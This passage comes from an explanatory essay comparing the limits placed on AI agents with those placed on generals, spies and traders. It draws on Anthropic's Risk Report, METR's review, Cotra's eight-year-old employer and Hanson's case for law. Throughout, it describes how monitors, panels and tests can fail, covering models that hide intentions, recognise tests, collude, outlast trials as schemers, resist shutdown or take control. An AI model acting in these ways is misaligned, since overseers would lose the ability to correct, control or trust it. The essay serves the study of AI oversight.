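The invoice manager would therefore need the original invoice and order, not just the agent's summary of them, and enough time to read both. The payment must wait for the manager's decision, and nobody should penalise the manager for a long queue. It would also help if the manager recorded a verdict before seeing the agent's, though this would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

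### Why the risk from current models is low

Anthropic's safety case for systems much more powerful than an invoice agent also depends on layers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to mid-July, argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. These safeguards include monitoring after the model has acted, sandboxes that restrict what it can reach and reviews of the code it writes. For a model that did have bad aims throughout its behaviour, Anthropic rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe.

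METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

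This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their judgement is still striking, because limited ability is the one safeguard that Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove.

The protection from limited capability may already be weakening. METR (2025) accepted an earlier Anthropic assessment partly because Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to do great harm. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment then rose from very low in February 2026 to low in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the July models, but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI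 research. One limit Anthropic lists for its case is that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

Greater ability also weakens several layers at once. A more capable model may do more of its planning without writing it down, recognise tests more often, find flaws that its judges can't follow and give the person making the last check a more persuasive explanation. In the invoice example, suppose a better agent raises the three rates from 10%, 50% and 60% to 20%, 70% and 80%. No rate more than doubles, but the share of harmful payments that gets through rises from 3% to about 11%.

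Developers can strengthen the other layers in the meantime. More capable models can serve as judges as well as agents, restrictions on access don't depend on how clever anyone is, and a company can test its monitors against models told to evade them. It is hard to know when those layers are strong enough to replace the one that is disappearing, and METR doubted that Anthropic's current methods would show this.

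If these methods are not strong enough in time, the remaining option is to hold the model back. Anthropic once committed to slowing down or stopping if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company has since dropped that unilateral commitment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

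## What the comparison with people shows

Nobody can test these methods on AI systems that do not exist yet. The closest thing to a long track record is what happened when people used similar methods on generals, spies and traders, and that record supports a simple argument:

1. People use the same three kinds of limit on each other.
2. Those limits sometimes fail.
3. AI systems resemble people in the respects that cause the failures, or are harder to limit.
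4. Therefore the limits are not foolproof for AI.

The conclusion that these limits aren't foolproof is modest, since they may still stop nearly everything. For current systems, it doesn't require the comparison with people, because researchers have seen the AI versions fail. Retraining restored some of the knowledge that filters had removed, and Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong. The comparison is more useful for guessing how later systems might get past their limits, and those guesses depend on why the limits on people failed.

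### Testing the premises

The limits used on people and on AI match closely for panels and divided duties, but less closely for capability limits. AI agents that wrote the same program separately shared failures, much as Knight and Leveson's students had. With divided duties, a person or a program controls a step that the agent cannot take alone. A ruler can keep an army weak, but nobody can bring up an adult who has read everything except biology, the kind of gap data filtering aims to create in a model. The case of the spy Klaus Fuchs is therefore little evidence of how well data filtering works. It does illustrate a problem that also applies to AI, because an employer cannot withhold dangerous knowledge from someone who needs it for the job.

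The historical record also overrepresents failures, because historians write more about the bank that collapsed than about the thousands that didn't, so a handful of famous disasters is a poor basis for estimating how often limits fail. But one real failure is enough to show that a limit is not foolproof, and Fuchs got his information from an office that was following the rules. In some cases the limit was missing, as at Barings, which had never divided its duties in Singapore. Those cases count too, because people will also run the limits on AI and will be tempted to make the same exceptions.

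The claimed resemblance between AI systems and people is easier to dispute. The principal-agent problem that Bostrom started from requires an agent who knows things the employer doesn't and wants something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that both conditions hold for agents built on language models, and cites evidence that some of them secretly pursue goals of their own. But in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited, though growing. Much of the harm they do comes from incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

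The argument still applies to AI that is merely incompetent, however, because limits on people also fail against honest mistakes. No one at Minot meant to send live warheads to Louisiana. An AI agent could also be disloyal to its user without aims of its own. Kolt points out that for-profit companies build these agents, and that an agent might use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models.

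Several causes of failure lie with the overseers, who have time to check only some of the work, share blind spots, and loosen rules that slow everyone down. These causes remain when the agent is a machine, so the conclusion would hold even if AI systems turned out to be quite unlike people internally.

### Ways in which AI is easier to limit

A developer can choose everything a model learns from, whereas a clerk's education is finished before a company hires them. The developer can also control whom the model talks to. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the conditions that discourage collusion are easier to arrange among AI systems than among people. When three models review the same payments, they see only what the company sends them, whereas three managers could discuss the payments privately.

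However, choosing the training material does not settle what a model learns from it. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, gives the example of a model that learns the invented word "thneeb" from pictures of objects that are all red and all the same shape. Most people would then apply the word to an object of that shape in another colour, whereas a neural network would probably apply it to a red object of a different shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the developer could not tell from the model's score that it had learned the wrong one.

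A company can also copy an AI agent and test it far more thoroughly than a clerk. At two minutes an invoice, a clerk would need over 1,500 hours, or most of a working year, to complete the 46,000 test cases that Littlewood and colleagues calculated. The clerk would also learn from the work, and so change slightly during the test. A thousand copies of the agent could finish in an afternoon and remain unchanged.

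Such a test gives confidence only about cases like the ones in it. An agent that can take any of 20 actions at each of 10 steps has about ten trillion possible sequences of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release can't cover them all, because agents are meant to handle situations that nobody wrote instructions for. It adds that testing long sequences costs much more than testing single answers. Models that can tell a test from real use make the problem worse.

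Another advantage is that a company can keep a record of everything its agent reads, writes and does, while a clerk can make a phone call that leaves no trace. Leeson hid his losses partly by changing which reports reached London, and a log he couldn't edit would have made the losses much harder to hide. But somebody has to read the log and understand it, and nobody can yet interpret most of the numbers inside the model, which are the most complete record.

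Finally, the company can roll an agent back. If a forged letter has corrupted the agent's notes, the company can restore yesterday's version, whereas it cannot make a clerk forget a bribe. Money the agent has already paid out is harder to recover, and restoring the agent does not recall an email or undo the theft of a secret. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work when an agent has taken an irreversible action. Rollback is therefore most useful when another limit delays the agent's actions.

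### Ways in which AI is harder to limit

An agent may work so fast that supervision comes too late. Suppose it could pay the month's 10,000 invoices in an hour, and a manager noticed a fault after ten minutes. By then the agent would have made nearly 1,700 payments, compared with about five for a clerk. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, covers failures such as oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene. The company can slow the payments, but it then loses some of the speed it bought the agent for.

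Kolt explains that under the common law, a human agent normally can't appoint a helper without the employer's consent, except in an emergency. Some AI agents can create others to do parts of a task, so a company that limits one agent has to make sure that the same limits apply to any agents the first one creates.

Copies of an AI model share all its faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 branches with one clerk each, and a new kind of forgery has a 1% chance of fooling each clerk. If the clerks err independently, the forgery will succeed at about ten branches. Suppose instead that every branch uses a copy of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that lets the forgery through. The average is still ten branches, but 99% of the time the forgery fails everywhere and 1% of the time it succeeds at all 1,000. A company that could absorb ten losses but not 1,000 would be safer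 with the clerks.

Judges drawn from the same source have this problem too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that having AI models write, defend and attack software in turn repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment under worse conditions, because the students in that experiment had only a similar education, while the models come from the same source. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that one malicious prompt could make all the agents fail together.

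*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objections to uniformity are weaker than critics suppose. It examines fields such as hiring and lending, where a single algorithm might replace many different human judgements. Anyone with several algorithms can combine them into one and use it everywhere, and it will perform at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. A company with identical agents can also repair a fault in all of them at once, which is much quicker than retraining 1,000 clerks. These are good replies where average quality matters most, but they are less reassuring about rare disasters, where the danger comes from every copy failing on the same day.

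An overseer may also lack the agent's skills. This is an old problem, since people often hire experts to do work they can't do themselves. A company that can't tell whether its engineer followed the safety standards can ask another engineer. But if an AI system becomes better than every person at some task, only another AI system can give a second opinion, and it may have the same faults.

### Nothing to lose

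The threat of punishment has reinforced the limits placed on people. A clerk who thinks about stealing also thinks about prison, and a missile officer who breaks the two-person rule can lose a career. When divided duties work on people, these fears are part of the reason. The limits alone would have to restrain an AI system that lacks such fears, so even an excellent record with people might make the limits look stronger than they would be for AI.

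Kolt considers how the usual penalties for people would work on AI agents. Switching off an agent is simpler than dismissing an employee, unless the business has come to depend on the agent or the agent can resist. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, but an AI agent values neither by default. It is also unclear whether an agent would care about disgrace. A developer might be able to make an agent care about these things, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

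The law professor Peter Salib sees more promise in giving AI systems something to lose. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), he argues that the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would reduce the risk that AI systems attack humanity, because a system that can earn what it wants through trade has less to gain from a fight. The proposal is most plausible for systems that already have their own aims. If an invoice agent has none, these rights would create the conflict of interest that Kolt describes.

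Retraining is the nearest thing to punishment that developers have now. It can be more powerful than punishment because it changes the system itself, not just the consequences of its choices. But OpenAI's experiments with penalising written reasoning showed that a model can learn to hide its intentions instead. A government can also punish the developer, who does have money and a reputation to lose and can decide how cautious to be.

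### The eight-year-old employer

Cotra, an AI safety researcher, offers a thought experiment about overseers who are less capable than the agent they oversee. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to ask for advice. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has no CVs or references and can judge candidates only by an interview or work trial that the child designs.

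In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for people who train a powerful model and judge it by its behaviour. The adults applying to run the child's company are of three types. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests, sycophants do whatever pleases the child now or fits the letter of the instructions, and schemers want the company for their own purposes. The child could ask for a five-year plan, but wouldn't know a good one from a bad one. Choosing the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own would mean running the company on an eight-year-old's judgement. A long trial run would reward anyone who kept the child happy, including a schemer waiting for the trial to end.

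*High-level hopes for AI alignment* asks whether the child could manage by limiting what the adult knows or may do, or by having the candidates criticise each other. The three methods would help to different degrees.

A capability limit is risky for a child hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, because the child doesn't know which abilities are dangerous. Hiring somebody who knows nothing about finance might prevent a clever theft, but that person might also bankrupt the company by accident.

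An architectural restriction suits the child better, if it is simple. An eight-year-old can understand a rule that nobody may sell the company for ten years, or that the bank must refuse any payment to the manager's relatives. These rules work without the child having to judge the manager's decisions. But somebody honest must run the bank, and a schemer may find a way around the rules that the child overlooked, such as paying a friend. If the rule instead requires the child's signature on every large payment, the child will probably soon sign whatever arrives.

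A panel could help even if the child can't tell the applicants apart. Suppose a third of them are saints, and the child hires three at random and lets any one of them block a plan. The chance that at least one is a saint is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. With ten hires it is about 98%. The child doesn't need to know which one is the saint, as long as the saint can recognise a harmful plan. But any schemer can also block a good plan, so the company may get very little done. The calculation also assumes that the applicants are different people. If all ten were copies of one model, they would all be the same type, and the chance of having a saint would still be one in three.

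Cotra reports that people disagree about whether AI systems could check each other in this way. Optimists think a developer could reward sycophants for exposing schemers. Pessimists expect most of the systems to be schemers, which would not be motivated by the reward and would eventually collude instead.

The child's position differs from ours in several ways, not all of them in our favour. The applicants are already adults, whereas a developer shapes a model from the beginning and can examine it at every stage. The child gets one trial per applicant, but a developer can run thousands and erase the model's memory after each. On the other hand, a child has some sense of what adults want, while a model's aims, if it has any, could be much stranger. Some optimists reject the three types because they expect a model to work more like a tool or a set of habits than like a person with long-term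 plans.

Today's overseers are also not generally in the child's position. Reid and colleagues describe current agents as highly capable in some fields and much weaker in others. Agents do best at work such as programming, where errors show up quickly, and struggle with long-range planning and law. A manager may therefore be in the child's position when an agent writes software, but more capable than the same agent at negotiating with a supplier. The thought experiment is a better guide to what might happen if agents became as capable in their weak fields as they are in their strong ones.

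### Hanson's case for law

The child in Cotra's story seems to live in a world without courts. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that leaving out such institutions makes AI look more frightening than it should. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse by hiring smarter agents. Economists have studied failures of delegation at length, usually assuming that agents reason perfectly, and they typically find modest losses. They have not found that smarter agents are more of a problem, other things being equal.

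Critics answered with real child monarchs, such as Edward V of England, who was twelve when his uncle and protector took the throne in 1483 as Richard III. This example is weak evidence, because advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. A stronger reply is that economists mostly study contracts that a court will enforce, and hardly ever study employers who reason less well than their agents. A search that included asking specialists found only two papers on such employers. Hanson also lists features that do make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, being hard to replace and being able to coordinate easily. Advanced AI systems might have all of these features, so the same research gives some reason to worry.

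Hanson has argued more broadly, since at least 2009, that people should care more about whether AI systems obey a shared law than about whether they share human values. *Seek Peace, Not Values* makes this case in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned of disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values. Hanson argues that people once feared strangers with good reason, but have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with them. These work between people who disagree deeply, provided each side knows roughly how the other will behave. Similarly, someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' opinions than about whether they respected a foreigner's savings.

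Hanson advises having AI systems and people live under the same institutions and mixing them so that alliances cut across the two groups. An AI system that relied on property law for protection from other AI systems would then have a reason not to destroy that law by robbing people. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson adds that fear of punishment and disapproval, more than kindness, keeps most people from breaking the law. For example, working adults could rob all the retired people today, but they don't. Anyone who joined a violent seizure of property would also have to fear being the target of the next one. Hanson does not claim that AI is harmless or that its values make no difference.

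That example is weaker than it looks. Workers have reason to protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves and many love someone who has, but an AI system will never become a human pensioner. If a clear rule could limit the first seizure to people, AI systems might not fear that they would be next. Law also needs an enforcer, and Reid and colleagues note that no central authority governs agents from different organisations when they meet on the open internet. Hanson's argument is strongest while human institutions can still detect and respond to crimes by AI systems. Those institutions would need the three methods to keep that power, so law can support the methods but probably can't replace them.

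### Two conclusions from human fallibility

Some people conclude that imperfect limits are acceptable for AI, because society already functions with imperfect limits on people. Others reject them because one AI failure could do far more harm than one person's. Both sides can accept every premise of the original argument, but they disagree about how bad the worst failure would be and what would happen after it.

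The relaxed conclusion assumes that failures are small enough to survive, that they don't all happen at once, and that whoever is responsible suffers enough from them to become more careful. Hanson's article in Quillette defends these assumptions most clearly. He expects many competing organisations to supply AI, with mostly gradual change. The worst failures would then resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm, which are terrible for those involved but usually don't affect the rest of the world. Since the organisations and their customers would suffer most of the harm, they would test and monitor their systems carefully. Where outsiders might suffer more, governments could extend liability and require insurance.

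This describes the invoice desk well, since insurance can repay a stolen $5,000 and the company can fix the fault before next month. It does not describe an AI system that takes control from people altogether, because no court would remain to award damages and no insurer could pay them. Identical copies also make it less safe to assume that failures come one at a time.

The alarmed conclusion assumes that an AI system has both the ability and the access to do irreversible harm, and that the limits could fail in exactly that case. If so, even very good limits may not be enough. Suppose ten developers each run one such system, and each system independently has a 0.1% chance of catastrophic failure per year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%. A bank would be happy to keep 99.9% of its traders honest each year because it can replace the ones who steal.

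Society trusts a few people with weapons that could kill millions, even though the limits on those people are also imperfect. This weakens the claim that imperfect limits are never acceptable when the stakes are so high. But the arrangement may still be unsafe, because the world may have avoided catastrophe by luck. Governments also place stricter controls on missile crews than on accounts clerks.

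Imperfect limits are also worth rejecting only if there is a better alternative. One alternative is not to build the system, and the case for that is strong if the system could do irreversible harm. Another is to rely on alignment instead, but alignment is imperfect too. If somebody will run the system regardless, it is better to have weak limits than none.

Much also depends on how much time people have to learn from small failures. Syria went through repeated coups over about two decades before Asad found an arrangement that kept him in power. People may not get as many attempts with AI. Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for a podcast, reports her view that there may be a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of systems too powerful to control. In that time, people would have to shift a great deal of AI labour from making AI smarter to making it safe. This is a guess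 about something that has never happened, but if it is even roughly right, people will have to do most of their learning beforehand, on weaker systems.
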